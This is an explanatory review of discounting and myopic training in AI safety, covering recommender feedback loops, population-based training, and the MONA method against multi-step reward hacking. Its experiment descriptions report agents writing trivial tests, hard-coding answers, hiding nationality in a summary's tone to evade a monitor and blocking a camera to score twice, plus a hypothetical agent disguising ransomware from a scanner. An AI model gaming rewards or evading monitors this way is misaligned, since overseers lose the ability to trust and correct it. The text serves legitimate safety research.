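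Pitis suggests two compromises. One is to reset the weights every N steps. In the work example, playing once and then working for 30 steps is already worth about 3.09, which is more than the value of always working, whatever happens afterwards. The first decision-maker therefore loses little by giving up control of the distant future. But with regular resets, the agent plays once every N steps.

The other compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting, gradually reduces the influence of old commitments. After each step, the new weight of a goal is

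η × (old weight × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight.

Here γᵢ is the goal's discount factor, γ is the combined discount factor, and the fresh weight is the weight the goal would get if the agent started again now. The agent keeps its original plan forever when η = 1 and starts again at every step when η = 0.

To test this, Pitis considers an agent that gradually shifts over the first ten steps from valuing constant play to valuing occasional play, which earns a reward only after a long enough break.

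| η | What the agent does | Return for the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the first decision-maker loses almost nothing, and the agent eventually adopts its new preferences. The trade-off depends on the example, and a designer still has to choose η.

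### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles on histories.

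If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward exists in a trivial sense. Every history has a utility, so the reward for each new event can be the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened. For a robot that should visit every room once, the reward for entering the kitchen depends on whether the robot has been there before.

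For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same event before each of them. The strength of the preference between the two must then change by a factor γ that depends only on that event. If γ = 1, for example, the agent is indifferent between these two coin tosses:

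- heads gives the event followed by A, and tails gives B alone
- heads gives the event followed by B, and tails gives A alone.

The event happens with the same probability in both tosses, so it shouldn't matter which future it delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, both depending only on the event, give

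utility(event, then future) = r(event) + γ(event) × utility(future).

A robot that follows its original plan for Alice and Bob satisfies the first four axioms, because it maximises the expected sum of their two returns. It violates the fifth because the same event multiplies a difference that matters only to Alice by 0.9 and one that matters only to Bob by 0.5.

Other goals violate independence, so no reward of any kind can express them exactly as an expected sum. Suppose a designer wants the fastest possible car with a crash risk below 1%. Two cars may both meet this limit, with the faster one closer to it. If the designer mixes each car with the same chance of a more dangerous option, only the faster car may go over the limit, and the designer would then prefer the slower one.

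Bowling and colleagues extend their result to goals held by a designer instead of the agent. The designer may observe things that the agent can't, and can use them to calculate the reward. But an agent trained on such a reward may not acquire the designer's goal.

### Should a machine have a built-in discount?

None of these axioms determines how patient an agent should be. In *Against Discount Rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that nobody should care less about an event just because it happens later. If each year of delay reduces the weight of suffering by 5%, saving one person from torture today is worth as much as saving 168 people a century from now. Yudkowsky also criticises would-be AI designers who want to limit a machine's planning horizon to a thousand years, because such a machine would be willing to destroy the galaxy in 1,001 years.

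Yudkowsky adds that any non-exponential discount curve leads to preference reversals. Someone might pay a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, and then pay another dollar in 2009 to switch back. This happens if the curve restarts from each new present, but an agent whose weights belong to fixed dates, as in Pitis's solution, has no reason to switch. Philosophers also disagree about whether exponential discounting is the right standard. According to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a constant rate for simplicity. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, challenges the common view that rational people must discount exponentially.

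Yudkowsky objects only to discounting for its own sake, not to discounting because of inflation, better investments or the risk of a catastrophe. Opponents of a built-in discount for machines argue that a machine can work out for itself when to favor earlier rewards, since it might break down before a reward arrives, the distant future is harder to predict and influence, and it will often have time to prepare later. Limited computing power has a similar effect. A weak chess program searches only a few moves ahead and misses sacrifices that would help it later, but a faster computer can search further with the same goal of winning.

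On this view, a fixed discount becomes inaccurate when circumstances change. Suppose a machine has a 5% risk of breaking down each year, which gives it an average life of 20 years. If it already accounts for this risk and the designer also sets γ = 0.95 per year, it counts the risk twice. The combined factor is 0.9025, which shortens its effective horizon to about 10 years. If engineers later make the machine more reliable, its estimate of the risk will fall, but the built-in discount will stay the same.

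An agent can also have reason to hurry even if it doesn't discount future rewards. Suppose an agent plays Go in a café forever, gaining 1 point for each win and losing 1 for each defeat. If it plays slowly, games take an hour and it wins 70% of them, for an average of 0.4 points per hour. If it plays quickly, games take 20 minutes and it wins 60%, for an average of only 0.2 points per game but 0.6 per hour. The agent should therefore play quickly.

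Defenders of built-in discounting use the same café to show what can go wrong without it. The agent can give up 50 points and a week of play to take lessons, which turn 1% of its remaining losses into wins. For a fast player who never stops, the first week of lessons uses up about 151 points, including those from missed games, and then brings in an extra 0.024 points per hour, so the agent makes up the points after about 37 weeks. Each further week of lessons also eventually gains more points than it uses up, so an agent with an endless future and no discounting always has a reason to take another. If it acts on this reason every week, it never plays again. The cause is its infinite patience, rather than the inconsistency that made Pitis's agent put off work forever.

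With discounting, the first lesson is worthwhile only if the agent's effective horizon is longer than about 38 weeks, and further lessons eventually stop being worthwhile. But a constant risk of breaking down would have the same effect. The example therefore shows that an agent needs some reason to stop investing, but not that the reason must be a built-in preference for earlier rewards.

Another defence of discounting is that a person can apply the same rule at every date and still give less weight to more distant outcomes. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, they value a life one year away at 95% of a present life, whether they are deciding today or a century from now. Any constant discount factor meets this condition, so fairness between dates does not by itself show that γ should be 1. Yudkowsky's objection depends on the stronger principle that a life counts equally whenever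 it is lived.

Some defenders also see a steep discount as a means of control, since an impatient machine gains little from long-term plans to acquire resources or influence. Opponents reply that a powerful machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous at any discount rate, so designers should focus on giving it the right goals. Both points may be correct, since a short horizon removes some reasons to acquire power but doesn't prevent harm that brings quick rewards.

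A machine could also respect people's impatience without being impatient itself. If Bob wants something today, the machine can count a delay as bad for Bob. But if it serves both Alice and Bob, it has to combine their two discount factors, and Pitis's theorem applies.

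## A short-sighted recommender that learned to change its audience

A steep discount can control a machine only if training with it makes the machine short-sighted. The steepest discount is γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that learners trained this way can still learn to give up immediate reward for more reward later.

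Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that recommend news. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them. For example, it might drive away people with unusual tastes or narrow the interests of those who stay. The researchers call a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data auto-induced distributional shift. Such a change can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions.

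In their terms, a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training. Setting γ = 0 should hide any incentive to change users for a later benefit.

### A test for short-sightedness

To check this, Krueger and colleagues built a very small environment based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent plays against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

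| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In both rows, cooperating earns the agent 0.5 less now than defecting, but it moves the agent to the bottom row for the next step, where every reward is 1 higher. An agent with γ above 0.5 should therefore cooperate, and one with γ = 0 should always defect. Krueger and colleagues wanted the learners to defect, and counted a learner as failing if it cooperated more often than it defected.

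The basic learner had one adjustable number, which set its probability of cooperating. It learned with γ = 0 using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. On its own, this learner almost always passed.

### How selection favours investment

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training (PBT). This method trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Here, a learner's score was its reward on the last of the T steps. Training within each learner is called the inner loop, and selection between learners is called the outer loop.

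Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. It gains 1 if it cooperated on the previous step, loses 0.5 if it cooperates now, and loses another 0.5 whatever it does. Its average reward is therefore

p − 0.5p − 0.5 = (p − 1) / 2.

A learner with p = 0.8 scores −0.1 on average, and one with p = 0.2 scores −0.4, so the outer loop tends to copy learners with a high p. But the inner loop lowers p, because it counts only the immediate loss of 0.5 from each act of cooperation. Which effect is stronger depends on the strength of selection. Learners failed more often when the population was larger, since it was then more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and when T was smaller, since the outer loop then acted more often.

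PBT produced cooperation even with T = 1, where each score covers only one step. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its current reward probably includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. A learner that has just switched to defecting earns 0.5 once, and PBT may copy it. But if it defects again, it earns −0.5 and drops towards the bottom of the ranking.

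To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer time scale, Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last T steps, and a Q-learning agent with no outer loop.

| Inner loop (γ = 0) | Outer loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | None | Almost always defected |
| REINFORCE | PBT | Often cooperated if the population was large and T was small |
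| REINFORCE | REINFORCE on total reward | Cooperated only if T was greater than 1 |
| Q-learning | None | Mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, from a special starting point |

Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be either one, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so the agent would defect. But the agent's behaviour affects which rewards it receives. While it mostly cooperates, cooperating earns 0 and an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent switches to defecting. Each consecutive defection after the first earns −0.5, however, so the estimate falls and the agent switches back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed near −0.07.

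These failures required an artificial start, in which Krueger and colleagues gave the agent a made-up memory of earning −0.5 by defecting and set its previous action to cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The failures show that γ = 0 is not a complete guarantee even without an outer loop, but they are weaker evidence than the results with PBT.

A learner that only made predictions failed in a similar way. It had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it stopped the other number from varying randomly on the next step. Ordinary training kept the prediction low, while PBT with a large population often pushed it above 0.5.

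None of these learners could have planned ahead. The policy trained with REINFORCE was a single probability, with no model of what would happen next. The outer loop produced behaviour that a patient agent would choose, without giving the learner a goal of increasing its later rewards.

### The toy recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on an article. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict the click. Its training took no account of later users.

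Each recommendation changed the audience in two ways. The user's type became more or less likely to return, depending on how much it liked the top article, and its interest in that kind of article rose slightly. A recommender could therefore make its task easier by shifting the audience almost entirely to one type or by narrowing users' interests.

In 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders trained separately with 20 trained using population-based training (PBT), which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. PBT raised accuracy faster. It also made the mix of users change faster and changed users' interests faster and by more overall. In most runs, a single type of user came to dominate after a few hundred steps.

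Some of this change would have happened with any recommender, because every recommendation in the simulation affects the audience. It is better to compare recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with PBT had changed their audience more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders could take advantage of the incentive.

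### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. With N learners and N copies, a learner returns to the same copy only after N steps. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner's average reward is now

q − 0.5p − 0.5,

where q is the probability that the previous learner in that copy cooperated. Without swapping, raising p by 0.1 increased a learner's own score by 0.05. With swapping, it reduces the score by 0.05 and gives another learner 0.1, so the outer loop now favours defectors as well. Swapping also breaks the link between a Q-learning agent's current action and the previous action in the same environment.

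The remedy reduced cooperation to almost the normal level in both small tests. The main exception was PBT with only ten learners and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With the remedy, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

In the toy recommender, context swapping had no clear effect on how much the audience changed under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the 20 simulated audiences become less alike over time, so the best recommendations for one are no longer the best for another. On a real platform, rotating algorithms between groups of users would also violate the method's assumption that the groups do not affect one another, because people share posts and follow each other across groups.

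### Does the result apply outside the toy?

The main objection is that Krueger and colleagues chose both the environments and the outer loop. They describe the news simulation as "an extremely crude representation of reality". PBT is an unusually powerful outer loop because within one run it repeatedly copies what the learners have learned, while many similar methods adjust only settings such as the learning rate. Even PBT needed a large population and frequent selection to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

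But companies have outer loops too. They commonly choose between recommendation algorithms with A/B tests, which try different versions on random groups of users. If a test lasts several weeks, a version that changes its users in the first week can score better in later weeks, even if it was trained with γ = 0. The same could happen with a language model trained to be myopic if its developers kept whichever version did best on long tasks. This selection is much weaker than PBT because a company compares fewer versions, and less often.

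A/B tests can also mislead. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a developer who tests a new algorithm while some users leave. During the test, the average quality of recommendations and the share of users leaving can give contradictory signals, even though better recommendations bring more users in the long run.

An outer loop can make an agent more short-sighted, too. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, studied agents whose outer loop adjusts γ during training. The outer loop is supposed to evaluate the agent with a higher, fixed discount factor, but standard methods estimate future rewards with a network trained for the agent's lower one. The estimates therefore undervalue later rewards and favour short-sighted policies. In a simple task that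 required a long horizon, γ never rose from its starting value of 0.95 and the agents failed. When Bonnet and colleagues added a separate estimate for the higher discount factor, γ rose and the agents solved the task.

Even a truly myopic recommender can change its users. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets the most clicks now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. In another of their examples, the longer horizon is the problem. Showing a user conspiracy theories gives a reward of −100 at first, but the user then becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100, so the total reward is positive from the third step onwards.

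*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which both myopic and far-sighted recommenders pushed users' preferences towards one point. The far-sighted recommender pushed more strongly and scored 35% worse than the myopic one on the paper's measure of unwanted change.

Some deployed recommenders are designed with long horizons, so they might favour lasting changes in users even without an outer loop. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes podcast recommendations that once maximised the chance of a user discovering a new show and later aimed for engagement over the following 60 days. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports a test in which a personalised long-term method increased median 60-day listening to recommended shows by more than 80%. Fewer people tried the recommended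 show, which was the outcome the short-term method maximised.

### Evidence from deployed recommenders

An experiment on the social network X found that its feed algorithm can change political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not.

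Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to a chronological feed. People who had chosen different feeds before the experiment may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party compared with one's own.

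The experiment shows that a deployed recommender changed some users' opinions, but not that its training or selection favoured the change. The algorithm showed posts with far more likes and comments than the chronological feed did, so it might have changed opinions just by selecting posts for immediate engagement.

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site resembling YouTube and found that politically slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' views (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

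In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Their five alternative algorithms, most designed to reduce polarization, lowered it by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds.

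Experiments of this kind may miss slower effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations can shape whom people follow, and temporarily moving some posts down the feed does not undo this. Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that people also learn from ranking which posts spread, and gradually change what they write. An experiment that alters the feeds of a few thousand readers barely affects that process.

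Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, observed a feedback loop on a large short-video platform. To reduce late-night use, the platform promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in which celebrities told people to go to bed. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and total use rose by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the campaign because the recommender had learned from people's responses and showed them more celebrity videos.

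Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign revealed that viewers liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated. In the toy news service, by contrast, seeing an article makes people more interested in similar ones. In both cases, people view more of what the system shows them, so a rise in viewing is not enough to tell whether their preferences have changed.

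## MONA and the use of an overseer's foresight

An agent trained with γ = 0 gets no credit for preparation, whether for a later reward hack or for useful work. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method that tries to keep the safety of short-sighted training while teaching the agent to plan. An overseer, either a person or an automated grader, judges how useful each action is likely to be later, and the agent immediately receives this approval as reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind introduced the method in *MONA* and tested it in three small environments.

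MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, the agent might block a camera and then break the rule that the camera is used to enforce. Developers usually deal with a reward hack by noticing it and changing the reward, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody notices.

### Which rewards an action gets credit for

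In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i gets credit for the whole return from that point on:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

In MONA, it gets credit only for

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The agent still earns later rewards, but each one counts only for the action at that step. To train an agent this way, Farquhar and colleagues cut every episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard learning algorithm.

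Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests, and the reward for the program is the share of those tests that it passes. With invented numbers and γ = 1, the credit for writing the tests might be:

| Tests the agent writes | Approval of the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
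| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training reinforces trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA slightly favours thorough tests. The grader only has to rate trivial tests a little lower, and doesn't have to identify them as the start of a reward hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also express this as a theorem. In their terms, an agent has an incentive to control anything on a causal path from its action to a reward that counts for that action. In ordinary training, such paths include every later state and reward. In MONA, they include only the state, reward and approval at the present step. The action may still affect later rewards, but training does not reinforce it for doing so.

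Rewarding every step is not enough to achieve this. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, explains that developers who reward individual reasoning steps typically still train the model to maximise the sum of those rewards. An early step can then get credit for a later hack.

### Three experiments

In the first two experiments, the agent was Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards and differed only in which actions got credit for them.

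One experiment used the programming task above. The agent wrote ten tests, and another copy of the model graded their validity and correctness but not how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote the program, with a small penalty for length. Because the model could already solve such problems, Farquhar and colleagues told it to act like a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

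After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent wrote programs that always returned the same value. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more reward, but the MONA agent's programs did much better on tests that the researchers had kept back.

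Part of this success may be due to the grader. If it had scored only correctness, trivial tests would have earned as much as thorough ones, and MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either. When Filan raised this point, Lindner replied that training would still not have pushed the agent towards trivial tests. He added that the grader probably gave thorough tests slightly higher scores, even though its instructions did not mention coverage. The researchers had not tried a grader that scored correctness alone.

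The second experiment concerned loan applications. In the invented data, every Welsh applicant should get a loan and no English applicant should. Comparing income with expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The agent then made a decision from the summary alone, with a reward of +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Without using nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

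The ordinary agent scored close to 1 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent as having very low debt relative to her income, but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money left over. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4 with either nationality.

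The monitor's penalty probably did not teach the agent to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the agent still conveyed it only through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

It is also unclear how well MONA would prevent hidden messages under stronger training. A summary might reveal nationality by accident, and MONA rewards the agent for using such clues when it makes the decision. Lindner told Filan that the agent may not have learned to do so because the training was too weak.

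In the third experiment, the agent could push two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from how well an agent that behaved as intended would do from each position.

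Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for the neural-network version of this experiment:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment that used no neural network.

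MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered the hack. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

The experiments also varied the agent's horizon. With accurate approval, looking only one step ahead was enough to solve the task, and longer horizons led to more hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. With random errors in the approval, a one-step agent became less reliable, but an intermediate horizon could still give good results without hacking.

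In all three experiments, the MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent but did more of what the designers wanted. The ordinary agent's extra reward came from the hacks, so these results provide little evidence of how much useful performance an agent would lose under MONA elsewhere.

### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Approval has to be based on a prediction, not on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with another version of the loan experiment. An untrained copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy's decisions.

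They describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer to finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses good plans whose value the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
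| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Gives almost the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the real task | Is the same as ordinary training |

The language-model experiments used the second method. An overseer who never sees results might approve of actions that look sensible but achieve nothing. One reply, in the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also called *MONA*, is that an overseer can correct such mistakes as the task goes on. For example, if an agent booking a table opens the restaurant's menu by mistake, the overseer can approve of going back. Another suggestion in the reply is to show the overseer the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click.

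Heath tested whether a learned model could provide the approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour and to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

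### Hacks that take only one step

MONA does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not. Similar cheating is common in deployed systems. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) reports that modern agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work.

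Flattery is another example. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually optimise one response at a time, which Lindner describes as already being a kind of MONA, but such a chatbot can still learn to tell users what they want to hear.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that reducing multi-step hacks to single-step ones is progress, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less power to do damage. This argument depends on the length of the step. Lindner suggests choosing the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe. An overseer might judge a research agent's approach after an hour of work, instead of judging its result after a day.

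A designer can also give the agent full credit for rewards over the next few steps and use approval only for what comes after. Unlike discounting, which gradually reduces the weight of later rewards, this method ignores every reward beyond a fixed point. A longer horizon usually improves performance and increases the risk of hacking, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and gets a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets a total of −91.

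Monitoring could complement MONA by catching single-step hacks. *Steering RL Training* compares several ways of using monitors when training a coding model. With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalising or discarding hacked attempts prevented hacking without making the model worse at coding. Less accurate monitors also reduced hacking but tended to harm coding performance.

In ordinary training, an agent can also learn to hide its behavior from a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that must earn money online and discovers that it can send out ransomware. If a scanner catches the code, the agent might learn to compress it to evade the scanner. A MONA agent would get no reward for the later profits, and an overseer would have no reason to approve of the compression.

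### How far an overseer's foresight can take an agent

An agent that relies on an overseer's foresight may never learn plans that the overseer cannot appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in order to avoid harmful plans that people can't understand.

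A MONA agent can still outperform its overseer, however, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Suppose the approval for each action is the return that an expert could expect if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert from every position. For example, if the expert's usual move would give them a 60% chance of winning and a different move would give them a 65% chance, the agent makes the different move. It can make an improvement like this at every turn. If the approval reflects the best possible play instead of the expert's, MONA finds the best policy, for the same reason that an ideal potential lets an agent look only one step ahead.

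Filan doubts that AlphaGo's move is a good example, because commentators began to understand it once they saw it. Other moves by Go programs make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. Filan proposes training a Go program on approval from a program that plays like a strong amateur, to see how far it can surpass its overseer. Lindner likes the idea. He expects that MONA could produce systems well above human level, though perhaps not as strong as those that ordinary training could produce with a reliable reward.

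In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA mainly for much more capable systems, or for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm. For those systems, they advised more monitoring first.

### Gaming the overseer's approval

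An agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its current action look good. Filan gives a version of an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because the book will sell well, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. The approval then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan.

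Lindner accepts that a policy of this kind could earn the most approval, but thinks training is unlikely to produce it. The first steps of a reward hack usually look strange or useless to a person, so they earn less approval than ordinary steps. The agent would have to start the hack by chance, and the overseer would have to approve of those first steps.

Filan replies that the danger is greatest when the overseer can foresee a high reward but not where it comes from. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve of the hack, and one who understands its source will reject it. For example, an overseer might correctly predict a company's profits without seeing that they will come from fraud. Lindner thinks this is uncommon when people imagine the consequences themselves, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market. He has no general method for designing approval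 that avoids the problem.

### Long-term thinking may emerge anyway

A trained system might acquire long-term goals even if training never rewards a long-term plan. One argument starts from the premise that any capable agent needs an accurate model of the world. A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one would think about rocks in the same way, and perhaps about the distant future too. Nobody knows how to train a system to think well about long-term effects without also making it care about them. On this view, a capable short-sighted agent is possible, but training is unlikely to produce one.

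A common reply is that an agent's goals need not depend on its intelligence, so a machine could be brilliant at making paperclips and still prefer one paperclip now to a hundred in a minute. Such a machine could exist, but training with γ = 0 might not create it, because developers choose the training objective and not the resulting motive.

The argument is particularly relevant to MONA, which trains an agent to choose actions that an overseer considers useful in the long run. Doing this well probably requires some understanding of the long run. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might reason about its own goals and take a single step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training would not reward that step, but the kind of agent that performs well in other respects might also be inclined to take it. They consider this outcome a reasonable concern but not an inevitable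 one.

The experiments do not settle the question, because they measured behaviour on the training tasks, and the agent that stopped blocking the camera was a small neural network that could not conceal a goal. An outer loop that selected MONA agents by their long-term results could also undo the myopic training, as in the previous section.

### A proposal to ban long-term planning agents

If developers cannot reliably make powerful agents short-sighted, another option is not to build agents that plan far ahead. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposed this in the *Science* article *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They want to ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

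The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, where Cohen was a research fellow, describes these agents in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (CHAI, 2024) as advanced systems that can think and act strategically over long periods. Cohen and colleagues are especially concerned about reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons far better than people do, but they apply the argument to all long-term planning agents. A MONA agent that carried out long plans might therefore fall under the ban, even though its training gave it no credit for later rewards.

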